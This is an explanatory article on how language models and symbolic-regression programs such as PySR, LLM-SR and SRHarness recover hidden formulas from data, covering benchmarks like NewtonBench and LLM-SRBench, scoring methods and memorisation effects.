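# How well language models recover hidden equations from data they query

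## The task: finding a hidden formula by choosing inputs

Equation discovery is the search for a formula that accounts for a set of measurements. Working by hand from thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations, Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Computer programs have done similar work since the 1970s, mostly on data already collected. More recently, researchers have given language models a version of the task that starts without any data. The model chooses inputs to a hidden function, receives the outputs, and then proposes a formula for the function.

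The task appeals to researchers because they wrote the hidden formula and can check a model's answer against it, whereas a scientist who proposes a law has no known answer to compare it with. That makes the task a small, controlled case of inductive reasoning, the step from particular observations to a general rule.

### The formal task

The hidden law is a function f of d inputs. At each step the model chooses values x = (x1, ..., xd) and receives y = f(x) + ε, where ε is measurement noise, which many benchmarks set to zero. Each choice of inputs, together with its output, is a query, and the query budget limits the number of queries or their total cost. When the model stops, it submits a formula f̂, usually as a short piece of code. A language model that works this way over several turns is an agent, and it sometimes runs its own programs between queries. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues,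 2025), a benchmark of altered physical laws, allows ten rounds of up to 20 input settings each, so at most 200 queries.

The older version of the problem, in which the data are fixed, is called symbolic regression. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for symbolic regression programs, defines the task over N pairs (xi, yi) with yi = f(xi) + εi. The program must find both the structure of f, meaning which variables and operations it contains and how they combine, and the constants, meaning the numbers in it. Ordinary regression finds only the constants, because the user has already chosen a straight line or some other form. The two versions of the task differ only in who picks the inputs, and a worked case shows how much that matters.

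### Four queries to an altered law of gravity

Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In one NewtonBench task Zheng and colleagues changed the exponent on the distance, so that the hidden law reads

F = C·m1·m2 / r^1.5

with a constant C that the model does not know either. A model that submits the textbook formula gets it wrong. A model that measures can get it right in four queries.

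Suppose C is 5. Setting m1 = m2 = r = 1 returns 5, the value of C, because every other factor equals one. Doubling m1 alone returns 10, doubling m2 alone also returns 10, and doubling r alone returns 1.768. Dividing these by the first output gives the ratios 2, 2 and 0.354. If F is proportional to an input raised to the power a, doubling that input multiplies F by 2^a, so a = log(ratio)/log 2. The exponents are therefore 1, 1 and −1.5, and the law is F = 5 · m1 · m2 / r^1.5.

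If the formula is a power law, it takes four queries to determine it. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C + a·log m1 + b·log m2 + c·log r, which is linear in the four unknowns log C, a, b and c, and each query supplies one such equation. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, built this calculation into a program that assists a language model on NewtonBench. The program varies one input at a time around a midpoint, makes at least d + 1 measurements for d inputs, fits a straight line to the logarithms and gives the estimated exponents to the model.

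All of this depends on the law being a single product of powers. A harder NewtonBench variant replaces the product of the masses with the square of their sum: F = C·(m1 + m2)²/r^1.5. The table compares the two laws, with the constants chosen so that both give 1 on the first query. The last column shows the power law that an agent would infer from the sum law's first four outputs.

| Query (m1, m2, r) | Product law | Sum law | Power law inferred from the sum law |
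|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.06 |

A ratio of 2.25 gives an exponent of 1.17. The inferred formula, (m1·m2)^1.17/r^1.5, fits all four outputs perfectly because there are four unknowns and four equations. The odd exponent doesn't reveal the mistake, since other laws in NewtonBench have exponents such as 0.9 and 1.3. A fifth query, with both masses doubled at once, is needed to expose the error. If the error goes uncorrected, the formula overshoots by a factor of nearly five when both masses are 100.

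Some additions to the law would not change the outputs of these four queries. For example, adding a term D·(m1 − 1)·(m2 − 1) to the original law would leave the outputs at 5, 10, 10 and 1.768 for any value of D, because at least one mass equals 1 in every query, which makes the term zero. An agent that had tried only r = 1 and r = 2 would also see no sign of a threshold, such as the exponent on r changing from 1.5 to 3 beyond r = 5.

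In the table's last row, the product law and the sum law agree, as they do whenever the two masses are equal, since (m + m)²/4 is m². If a fixed table contained only pairs of equal masses, no method of analysis could tell the two laws apart, no matter how many measurements it held. The law is not identifiable from such data, meaning that the data cannot single it out from its rivals even in principle. An agent that chooses its own inputs can distinguish the two laws by making the masses unequal once, but it can also waste its queries or stop too soon.

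### What the data leave open

Infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of queries, even when the solver chooses the inputs. Given a formula that fits n queries, one can add a term that is zero at exactly those n points, such as k times the product of the squared distances from x to each of them. Each value of k gives a different function that fits the data exactly. Another query eliminates almost all of these functions, but the same construction with n + 1 points gives infinitely many more. Settling on one formula therefore requires a preference among formulas that does not come from the data.

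Zheng and colleagues prove that finitely many noiseless queries are enough to solve any NewtonBench task, and the preference enters through their assumptions. They assume that the hidden law belongs to a finite list of structures, built from a fixed set of operators up to a maximum size. They also assume that there is a finite set of inputs on which no two structures from the list can produce the same outputs, whatever their constants. The solver queries those inputs and tries to fit constants to each structure in turn, and exactly one structure can reproduce the outputs. The argument fails without the finite list. The proof also gives no specific number of queries, so it does not establish that 200 are enough.

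Noise makes it even harder to identify the right formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which are indistinguishable at large x if the data are slightly noisy. At x = 100 the two formulas give 10,000 and about 10,004.6, a difference of less than 0.05%. At x = 0.1 they give 0.01 and about −2.29. An agent that has considered a logarithm can test inputs near zero, but someone with a fixed table that starts at x = 50 can't.

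The commonest preference is for simplicity. In the standard formulation, which Kahlmeyer and colleagues set out, a program looks for the formula h that minimises

average error of h on the data + λ·(complexity of h)

where λ sets how much extra error the user will accept in return for a shorter formula. The artificial terms described above lose under this rule, because they make the formula longer and the fit no better. The rule is a bet that the laws worth finding are short. It has paid off often in physics, but nothing in the data guarantees it.

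Background knowledge helps narrow the choice of formula. For example, the units must match on both sides of an equation, and a force between two bodies should stay the same when the bodies swap labels. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe a system called AI-Descartes that generates candidate formulas from data, then uses an automated theorem prover to check how close each one comes to following from a stated body of theory. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also treats fit and simplicity as insufficient, and adds physical constraints, sensible behaviour in the relevant regime and scientific meaning in context as criteria.

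Such knowledge can also mislead. One of the altered gravity laws is F = C·m1/r², in which the second mass has no effect. An agent that trusted the symmetry between the bodies might measure the effect of one mass and wrongly assume the other had the same effect. Language models are at greater risk of this than earlier programs, because the words "mass" and "distance" are enough for them to recall Newton's formula. A model's textual prior is what it expects of a law before it sees any data, based on the variable names, the task description and remembered formulas.

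### Formulas as trees, and programs that search them

A program that searches through formulas needs a way to store and alter them, usually an expression tree. The tree's end points, or leaves, are variables and numbers, and each inner node is an operation applied to the branches below it. For C·m1·m2/r^1.5, the top node is a division. One of its branches uses two multiplications to join C, m1 and m2, and the other raises r to the power 1.5. The program computes the formula's value from the leaves upwards.

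The tree also gives a rough measure of complexity, the number of nodes. The altered law has nine: five leaves and four operations. The sum law C·(m1 + m2)²/r^1.5 has eleven, and so does the mistaken formula C·(m1·m2)^1.17/r^1.5. Both fit the four queries in the table, so we can't choose between them by counting nodes. The fifth query is a better basis for choosing than a preference for whole-number exponents, which would correctly favor the sum law here but lead to mistakes on other NewtonBench laws.

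Testing every tree up to a given size soon becomes impractical, because the number of trees grows at least exponentially with the number of operations and each constant can take infinitely many values. The field has largely developed by finding ways to avoid this exhaustive search. BACON, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, used rules of thumb to guide its search and rediscovered several simple physical laws from idealised data. John Koza's work in the 1990s popularised genetic programming, which evolves formulas by a process modelled on natural selection. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University released Eureqa, an easy-to-use genetic programming tool that many scientists adopted and that later became a commercial product.

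AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, trains a neural network to imitate the unknown function, then tests the network for symmetries and for ways to split the problem into smaller ones. The network lets it query inputs that aren't in its fixed table of data, but the answers are approximations and only as good as that data. AI Feynman recovered 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while Eureqa recovered 71. Programs have also chosen real experiments before. Mandve and Fernando cite earlier work by Josh Bongard and Lipson, who combined inferring a model with choosing informative perturbations.

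PySR, a free genetic-programming package, is the current standard among conventional programs. Cranmer (2023) describes its procedure in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. With that paper's default settings, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. PySR creates 40 separate populations of 1,000 small random formulas, such as 3.2 + m1.
2. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and holds a tournament. The one with the best score wins with probability 0.9; otherwise PySR sets it aside and gives the next best the same chance.
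3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, for example by changing a number, replacing a plus with a times, inserting a node or cutting a branch down to a single variable. About once in a hundred times it takes two winners and swaps branches between them instead, an operation called crossover.
4. It may throw the mutated copy away if the change made the fit worse. Early in a cycle it tolerates most bad changes, later on few.
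5. The new formula takes the place of the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst one would be the more obvious choice, but Cranmer cites evidence that removal by age keeps a population from settling too early on one form.
6. After many such rounds PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and runs a standard numerical optimiser on their constants.
7. Some formulas migrate between populations, and the cycle starts again.

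The sixth step matters a good deal for the gravity example. Once the search finds a formula of the form C·m1·m2/r^k, with k equal to 2, 0.7 or a similar value, the optimiser can adjust k to 1.5. Mutation alone would have to find that number by chance. Cranmer simplifies expressions only occasionally because simplifying can remove useful intermediate steps. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, so simplification would delete it, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be part of the answer.

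PySR returns a list of formulas, called the hall of fame, containing the most accurate one it has found at each level of complexity. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes this list as a Pareto front, a set in which no member is beaten on both error and complexity. For noiseless data from the altered gravity law, the list might start with a bare constant, which fits badly. C·m1·m2, with five nodes, captures the dependence on the masses, C·m1·m2/r improves on it at seven, and at nine nodes the error drops to zero, so longer formulas bring no improvement. With noisy data, the error keeps falling slowly beyond nine nodes because longer formulas can fit the noise, and someone has to decide when the gain in accuracy is too small to justify a longer formula. PySR also penalises formulas of sizes that are already common in the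 population, so that the search keeps working on both short and long formulas.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran PySR and several competing programs, all on default settings, on 1,000 formulas that they keep secret. PySR recovered 29% of them, gplearn recovered 5%, and three others recovered essentially none. Length is the main obstacle. On a public set of physics formulas, PySR was near perfect when the formula had one to three operations and close to zero when it had more than 13. A language model can propose a long formula in one step if it has reason to expect that formula. PySR uses only the numbers in each column, so it can't make use of the fact that a column holds masses.

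### Three kinds of score

A benchmark can score a submitted formula on whether it has the right structure, how close its predictions are to the true outputs, or how well it predicts outside the range of the data. These measures often give conflicting results.

Symbolic accuracy is the share of tasks in which the submitted formula has the same structure as the hidden law, usually ignoring fitted constants. This is hard to judge because one formula can take many algebraic forms. Zheng and colleagues use a second language model as the judge, which matched human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. They instruct it to accept a different value of the constant C but reject an exponent of 2.02 where the law has 2, so exponents count as structure. Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead count a formula as recovered if it differs from the truth only by a constant offset or a constant factor, which they test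 at 1,000 random points. A wrong decay rate inside an exponential fails this test but should pass NewtonBench's judge, so success rates from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues also give partial credit. If the true formula is (x + y)·z and the submitted one is (x + y) + z, their trees share four of six distinct sub-expressions, so the score is about 0.67.

Each benchmark defines numerical error differently. NewtonBench takes the root of the average of (log(1 + ŷ) − log(1 + y))², where y is the true output and ŷ the predicted one. For large outputs, this measures proportional error, which suits quantities that range over many orders of magnitude. For outputs far below 1, it barely registers even large mistakes. If the true value is 0.001, a prediction of 0.01 is ten times too high but contributes a difference of only 0.009. Mandve and Fernando found another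 problem when they recomputed such scores. One submission for an altered law of refraction returned a prediction at only 770 of the 4,259 test points where the true law has a value, but it still received a finite error of 0.957 because the calculation skipped the missing points.

An out-of-range test uses inputs or conditions that the model could not observe. In an example from Kahlmeyer and colleagues, a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling follows the temperature closely over that period, but later predicts that the object will become colder than the room. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses this kind of test for its evaluation, scoring forecasts for withheld experimental conditions without checking whether the recovered formula matches the hidden one.

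A small example with three submissions shows how the scores can diverge. The hidden law is the altered gravity law with C = 1 and both masses fixed at 1, so F = 1/r^1.5, and the data cover only distances from 1 to 2.

| Submission | Same structure? | Error at r = 1.25 | Error at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r^1.52 | No | 0.4% too low | 4.5% too low |
| 1.3/r^1.5 | Yes | 30% too high | 30% too high |
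| 2.71 − 2.24r + 0.53r² | No | 3% too high | about 1,000 times too high |

Under symbolic accuracy, only 1.3/r^1.5 counts as correct, although it has the largest error inside the range. A test on fresh points between 1 and 2 would rank the polynomial well above it, since the polynomial stays within 5% of the truth there. Only a test at larger distances shows that the polynomial is useless as a law. The formula 1/r^1.52 does best in both numerical tests but fails on structure. Whether it should fail depends on what the formula is for. An engineer could use it, but a physicist who wants to know why the exponent is 1.5 would be trying to explain 1.52 instead.

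Symbolic accuracy and numerical exactness can't replace each other. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) calls symbolic accuracy stricter because a close approximation can have the wrong form. 1/r^1.52 is such a case, but 1.3/r^1.5 passes the symbolic test and fails the numerical one.

The choice of queries also affects these scores. For gravity, NewtonBench draws its test distances from between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, regardless of which distances the model queried. If an agent stopped after the four queries in the worked example, which used r = 1 and r = 2, about 70% of the test distances would be larger than any it had tried.

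## LLM-SRBench: formulas from fixed tables, with and without variable names

Researchers first tested language models on equation discovery by giving them a fixed table of data, usually with a description of what each column measured. The models made no queries.

The 100 equations from Feynman's lectures turned out to be a poor test set for language models, though they were the obvious choice. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, found that their system reached low error on those equations in fewer than 20 rounds of proposals, too fast for a real search. They also found that the language model Mixtral predicted the text of its own answers more easily on the Feynman problems than on four problems they had made up. Both results suggest that the models were reproducing formulas from their training data.

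*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 239 problems meant to keep models from reciting memorized equations while still letting them use some scientific knowledge. The 111 problems in LSR-Transform rewrite known physics equations, and the 128 in LSR-Synth add invented terms to standard scientific models.

### Known equations solved for another variable

An LSR-Transform problem starts from a Feynman equation, swaps the output with one of the inputs and solves for the new output. One of the originals gives the mean energy stored in a driven oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that a motor shakes:

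E = ¼·m·(ω² + ω0²)·x²

Here m is the mass, ω the frequency of the shaking, ω0 the spring's natural frequency and x the amplitude. Solving for the mass gives the rewritten problem:

m = 4E / ((ω² + ω0²)·x²)

A row with m = 2, ω = 1, ω0 = 2 and x = 3 has E = 22.5. E is the output in the original problem but an input in the rewritten one, where the solver has to find a formula for m in terms of E, ω, ω0 and x. The same equation also yields a problem with ω as the output, ω = √(4E/(m·x²) − ω0²).

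Rewriting the 100 originals produced 471 candidates. Shojaee and colleagues removed 53 that a computer algebra program failed to solve. They removed another 307 for being much longer than the originals, because they wanted the difficulty to come from the unfamiliar form rather than length. They also set out to exclude any problem that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could answer without seeing data.

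### Standard models with invented terms

LSR-Synth covers reaction rates in chemistry, population growth in biology, damped oscillators in physics and the stretching of materials under stress. For each topic, GPT-4o listed terms that normally appear in such equations, then invented others that do not. Shojaee and colleagues combined both kinds of term into equations, checked that a numerical solver could handle them and had GPT-4o judge their novelty. They gave the equations that passed to two subject experts.

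For a reaction that uses up a substance with concentration A, the standard terms include −k·A and −k·A². One of the invented terms is A²/(1 + β·A⁴), with a constant in front. An illustrative hidden law built from these parts is

dA/dt = −k·A − c·A²/(1 + β·A⁴)

The next table sets k, c and β to 1 and compares this law with two textbook formulas.

| Concentration A | Hidden law | −A − A² | −A |
|---|---|---|---|
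| 0.01 | −0.0101 | −0.0101 | −0.0100 |
| 0.1 | −0.110 | −0.110 | −0.100 |
| 1 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −10.01 | −110 | −10.00 |

The law is almost identical to the first textbook formula at low concentrations and to the second at high ones, so the invented term's shape is visible only in between. An agent that could make queries would take most of its measurements around A = 1, but a solver with a fixed table can use only the rows it is given. The benchmark simulates each reaction for 60 units of time and records it at 5,000 evenly spaced moments. With the constants above and a starting concentration of 1, A drops below 0.01 before time 5, so the invented term supplies less than 1% of the rate in more than 90% of the rows. The tables contain no noise, so the term is still detectable, but a solver that ignores it loses very little accuracy on most rows. The benchmark draws its constants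 at random, so the problem will be milder for some laws.

LSR-Synth also has an out-of-range test. The solver gets data from the first 4,500 time points, and the test uses the last 500. For materials, the test uses the last 500 points in order of temperature.

### The LLM-SR loop

LLM-SR did best of the methods tried on LSR-Transform at publication. Like PySR, it evolves a population of formulas, but it has a language model write new candidates instead of mutating old ones at random. With the settings used for LLM-SRBench, the loop runs as follows.

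1. The program assembles a prompt with a short description of the problem and its variables, the code that will score each answer, and one or more example formulas. The first example is a plain linear formula.
2. The language model writes four new candidates as short Python functions. Each fixes the structure and leaves the constants blank, which is why the paper calls it a skeleton. For the oscillator, a skeleton might be p0·E/(ω0²·x²), with p0 unknown.
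3. A standard optimiser, usually one called BFGS, adjusts the blanks until the formula fits the table as closely as it can.
4. The program scores the fitted formula by its mean squared error and discards any candidate that crashes or runs for more than 30 seconds.
5. It stores a candidate if it beats the best so far in its population. There are ten populations, which evolve separately so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.
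6. For the next prompt it picks a population at random and draws two of its formulas, favouring high scores and short programs. The model then has to write an improved version of them.

The skeleton in step 2 is the textbook formula for an undriven oscillator, m = 2E/(ω0²·x²), which is exact when ω equals ω0. For the row above, it gives a mass of 1.25 instead of the true value of 2, and no single value of p0 fits rows with different ratios of the two frequencies. Once the model writes p0·E/((ω² + ω0²)·x²), the optimiser returns p0 = 4 and the error drops to zero. The model therefore doesn't have to guess the 4, but it does have to work out that ω is missing, and its only information about the data is which earlier formulas scored well.

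In April 2025, the best symbolic accuracy on LSR-Transform was 31.5%, or 35 of the 111 problems. LLM-SR reached this with GPT-4o-mini, using up to 1,000 model calls per problem. GPT-4o-mini alone, given the descriptions but no data, solved 8 problems. Judging by these figures, most of the 35 solutions came from the search rather than from recall.

The problems with invented terms, LSR-Synth, were harder. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1% as the best score, but that is for materials science only. The best score was 25.3% in biology, 11.1% in chemistry and 9.9% in physics. Accurate predictions were far more common than correct structures. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini predicted every test point to within 10% on 88% of the materials problems, but found the right structure on only 20%. GPT-4o judged the structures with the constants removed, and it agreed with human judges in 94.6% of 130 checks.

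LLM-SRBench also compares original and rewritten Feynman equations of equal length. Solvers did much worse on the rewritten ones, even when the formulas had 15 nodes or fewer. Length can't explain that gap, so familiarity with the originals probably does.

### SR-Scientist and SRHarness

*SR-SCIENTIST* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gave the language model direct access to the table. The model acts as an agent with two tools. One runs code that the agent writes to analyse the data. The other takes a skeleton, fits the constants and returns the error. Each round lasts up to 25 turns. The system then stores the formulas the agent tried and starts a new round with the best of them in the prompt. With 40 rounds, the total is again about 1,000 model calls.

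The analysis tool helps because it lets the agent look for patterns in a formula's errors. In the oscillator example, an agent could divide the true masses by those that the formula p0·E/(ω0²·x²) predicts and find that the ratio falls as ω rises, which shows that ω is missing and roughly how it enters. LLM-SR, which gets only a single error score, would have to guess this. On LSR-Synth, Xia and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least 95% of the test predictions were within 1% of the true values. Using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the agent solved 63.6% of the problems with the tool and 35.7% without it. Using GLM-4.5-Air, the tool made hardly any difference (48.3% with it and 46.5% without). GPT-OSS-120B tended to use the tool to examine the errors of its current formula, while GLM-4.5-Air mostly used it to compute averages, correlations and other summary statistics.

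Xia and colleagues left LSR-Transform out of their main tests because the error on nearly half of its problems was already very small after the first round, which made them suspect memorisation. That suspicion is reasonable, but a first round can include 25 turns of analysis, so quick success is weaker evidence of memorisation here than it was for LLM-SR.

SR-Scientist's score on LSR-Transform comes from a later comparison by a laboratory at Tsinghua University, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026). With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a small and cheap model, SR-Scientist reached a symbolic accuracy of 62.16% (69 of 111 problems). The laboratory's own system, SRHarness, reached 93.69% (104 of 111) with the same model.

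A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools, stores its results and decides when it should stop. SRHarness doesn't prescribe a search strategy. It supplies three services that earlier systems had built piecemeal:

- A common interface covers data analysis, numerical fitting, symbolic search and scoring, so the model can choose an operation without writing the code for it each time.
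- A permanent record holds every candidate formula together with its errors, its complexity and where it came from. The record sits outside the conversation and survives when the conversation is cut short or restarted.
- A run manager continues, branches, restarts or ends lines of search, and recovers from crashes.

The record addresses a weakness that Xia and colleagues acknowledge in SR-Scientist, which passes on only its best formulas, so a new round may waste time on ideas that an earlier round rejected. The Tsinghua team tested each service by restricting it on a version of LSR-Transform without variable names. Limiting the record to the best formulas lowered symbolic accuracy from 74.47% to 66.67%, and restarting too often lowered it by the same amount. Leaving the model only a tool for running code lowered it from 79.28% to 67.57%. These losses are all much smaller than the 31-point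 lead over SR-Scientist on the named problems, so the lead probably comes from the services in combination, or from details that the tests did not isolate.

### Answering with no data at all

The score of 93.69% may partly reflect recall rather than discovery, because models can solve some of the rewritten equations in LSR-Transform without data. In an appendix to NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues gave models only the problem descriptions. GPT-4.1 answered 35.14% correctly and o4-mini 34.23%. Three open models, Qwen-3-next, Kimi-K2 and Nemotron-ultra-253b, scored between 28% and 34%.

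In one of the printed problems, o4-mini had to find the mass m of a driven oscillator as a function of mean stored energy, driving frequency ω, natural frequency ω0 and amplitude x, all of which were named in the description. The model wrote down the oscillator's energy at each instant, which is the sum of a term proportional to ω²·sin²(ωt) and one proportional to ω0²·cos²(ωt). Over a full cycle, sin² and cos² each average one half, so the mean energy is ¼·m·x²·(ω² + ω0²). The model then solved for m and got the correct formula without using any measurements.

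The model did more than recite text, since it derived the formula and did some algebra. But it did no induction, because its answer doesn't depend on the data. The rewriting of equations in LSR-Transform does little to prevent this when a model knows the original law and can rearrange it. Screening with Llama-3.1-8B could only remove problems that a small model could recall, and it missed some of those, since the same model later answered 3.6% of the finished problems without data.

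GPT-4.1's blind score is also higher than the previous record with data, 31.5%. So some of the rise since April 2025 must come from newer models being better at recalling and rearranging formulas, regardless of the software around them. All three models given the same kind of blind test on NewtonBench's altered laws scored zero, even when they were told in the prompt that the law had been changed.

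### Removing the names

Another way to block recall is to keep the table but remove the scientific context and meaningful variable names, as the anonymised version of LSR-Transform does. The oscillator problem becomes four unlabelled columns of inputs and one of outputs, and the answer is 4a/((b² + c²)·d²). The table below shows 机器之心's figures for this version beside the earlier results. The last column converts each percentage into a number of problems.

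| Solver | Language model | Names and context | Symbolic accuracy | Problems solved, of 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | GPT-4o-mini | Given | 7.21% | 8 |
| No data | GPT-4.1 | Given | 35.14% | 39 |
| LLM-SR | GPT-4o-mini | Given | 31.53% | 35 |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Given | 62.16% | 69 |
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Given | 93.69% | 104 |
| Codex | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Removed | 20.72% | 23 |
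| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Removed | 39.64% | 44 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | Removed | 68.47% | 76 |
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Removed | 72.97% | 81 |

Without variable names, SRHarness solved 23 fewer problems and SR-Scientist 25 fewer, so both systems had been using their textual priors. SR-Scientist lost over a third of its successes, while SRHarness lost less than a quarter. SRHarness still found 81 formulas from the numbers alone, so it does not mainly recite memorized formulas.

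The drop can understate how many of the named problems a system answered from memory. A system might recite a formula when it sees the names but still be able to work it out from the data when it doesn't, and such a problem would not count toward the drop. GPT-4.1 could answer 39 problems without seeing the data, compared with the 23 that SRHarness lost when the names were removed. The models are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that many problems can be solved either way.

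Removing the variable names takes away legitimate background knowledge as well as the remembered formula. For example, one rewritten law gives the distance from an electric dipole as r = √(p·cos θ/(4πε·V)). A physicist who knows that one column is an angle will try a cosine early, and would also do worse without the label. Because the anonymised test removes both kinds of help at once, it can't show how much each loss contributes to the drop in performance.

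Deleting the variable names also leaves the hidden formulas unchanged. They are still textbook physics, full of squares, square roots and simple quotients, which a model trained on physics will tend to try first. The 72.97% score therefore measures how well a model finds familiar kinds of formula in unlabelled numbers, and is weaker evidence of how well it would find unfamiliar kinds.

Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, has no score with variable names in this comparison, so how much it drops without them is unknown. Its score without names depends heavily on the model: replacing DeepSeek-v4-flash with GPT-5.5 raised it from 23 problems to 76, with no software made for equation discovery. SRHarness solved five more problems than Codex with GPT-5.5. That lead is too small to rank the two, because the complete SRHarness's own scores on the anonymised problems ranged from 72.97% to 79.28%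 in the reported experiments, a spread of seven problems.

### Language models against PySR

PySR never sees variable names, so it is a useful baseline for what can be recovered from numbers alone. On LSR-Synth, Xia and colleagues found that it met the 1% standard on 29.5% of problems. LLM-SR scored between 24.6% and 41.1% depending on the language model, and did worse than PySR with two of the five models. SR-Scientist scored between 32.3% and 63.6%. LaSR, which adds language-model suggestions to a PySR-style search, scored between 11.9% and 16.0%. However, PySR could test 100,000 formulas per problem, while the language-model methods could test at most 1,000 (SR-Scientist's limit was set in turns). LaSR's low score may be due more to that limit than to its approach.

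The methods differ much less in symbolic accuracy. Of the 129 hidden laws in this version of the set, PySR recovered six (4.65%), LLM-SR at best seven (5.43%) and SR-Scientist at best ten (7.75%). Most of SR-Scientist's numerical successes were therefore close approximations with the wrong structure, as one might expect when an invented term barely affects most rows. SRHarness has since reached 92.4% numerical accuracy on the out-of-range part of LSR-Synth with a newer DeepSeek model, but high numerical accuracy has not implied the right structure in the past.

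*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer advantage for language models. To find the equations of nonlinear dynamical systems, a language model proposed formulas and revised them over hundreds of rounds. PySR had much larger errors, especially on out-of-range tests. Among the language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 improved faster and ended with lower errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

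There is still no comparison on formulas that no model could have memorised, though ERBench's secret formulas would allow one. They have no scientific labels, and the website shuffles the problems, rows and columns for every participant and returns only overall scores, so nobody can piece together the answers from repeated attempts. Kahlmeyer and colleagues have so far tested only conventional programs and a specialised neural network, E2E, on it. PySR did best, and its formulas shared on average about half of their sub-expressions with the true formulas. E2E, which was trained on millions of examples to turn a table directly into a formula, recovered none. In a separate test, E2E and two similar networks often failed to recognise even x² once the inputs were shifted away from the range used in training. Other learned priors may fail in the same way, though a language model that can run code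 and check its guesses has ways to correct its mistakes that these networks lack.

More data would not help PySR much on easy problems. On 40 of the Feynman equations, it recovered 96.5% with five data points per input variable and all of them with 80. A language model might help more with the long formulas that PySR fails to recover, by guiding its search.

### Who should write the equation

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, tested which part of equation discovery a language model should do. In their system, LLM-PySR, the model controls the search by reading the problem description and choosing which variables, operations and transformations PySR may use and how complex the formulas may become. PySR then searches within those limits. The system selects which formulas to keep using fixed numerical rules and gives the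 model a summary of what worked for the next round.

They compared this with two variants. In one, the language model writes the skeletons itself, as in LLM-SR. In the other, PySR generates the formulas and the language model selects which to keep. They also ran PySR alone and two existing systems, LLM-SR and DrSR, in which a language model does most of the search. Every language-model method used GPT-5.1. The results below are averages over 74 Feynman equations. Normalised error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true outputs, so a perfect formula scores 0 and always guessing the average scores 1. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost.

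| Who does what | Predictions within 10% of the truth | Normalised error | Tokens per equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model steers PySR | 95.8% | 0.034 | 91,000 |
| Model picks among PySR's formulas | 95.2% | 0.030 | 103,000 |
| PySR alone | 92.2% | 0.104 | none |
| Model writes the skeletons | 89.2% | 0.387 | 450,000 |
| LLM-SR | 89.2% | 0.051 | 2,208,000 |
| DrSR | 66.5% | 0.169 | 2,835,000 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that language models should guide the search, with numerical tests used to judge the results. The evidence for efficiency is strong, since steering used about 4% of LLM-SR's tokens. The evidence for accuracy is weaker, because scores varied so much between equations that the 3.6-point lead over PySR alone is only about one standard error, and steering and picking are practically tied. The test used the original Feynman equations, which language models are most likely to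 have memorized, yet even there writing the formulas directly was no more accurate than PySR.

Results differed more between the roles on seven harder problems, though seven is too few for firm conclusions. When the language model wrote the formulas, it did almost perfectly on familiar structures but failed badly on unusual laws for bacterial growth and for stress in materials. When it picked among PySR's formulas, it did poorly on one of the oscillator problems, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the model's insensitivity to small differences in error. Steering did well on both familiar and unfamiliar laws.

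They explain the pattern with a bound on how much worse the final formula can be than the best one available. Leaving out constant factors, it has three parts:

excess error ≤ pruning bias + estimation error + search error

Pruning bias is the accuracy lost when the model's restrictions exclude the best formula. Estimation error comes from having limited data, and search error from stopping before the search is complete. Restricting the search reduces estimation error and search error but can increase pruning bias. For example, a formula with six places for an operation has a million possible arrangements with ten operations to choose from, and 15,625 with five. But if cosine is among the five dropped, the search can't find the dipole law. A model that writes skeletons itself restricts the search most severely, to the few formulas it proposes. When the model also makes the final choice, its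 mistakes in choosing add a fourth term. The bound doesn't show how large these terms are in practice, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

*Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) objects that people still design most of the harness by hand. It describes a system that improves the harness itself, then freezes the best version and reuses it on new problems.

Xie and colleagues also applied their system to a problem with no known answer, predicting how many charging cycles a lithium-ion battery will last. The data came from 124 cells. The system settled on a single measurement, the largest drop d in the discharge curve between the 10th and the 100th cycle, measured in ampere-hours, and returned this formula for the lifetime N:

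log10 N = 3.208 − 9.535·d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|

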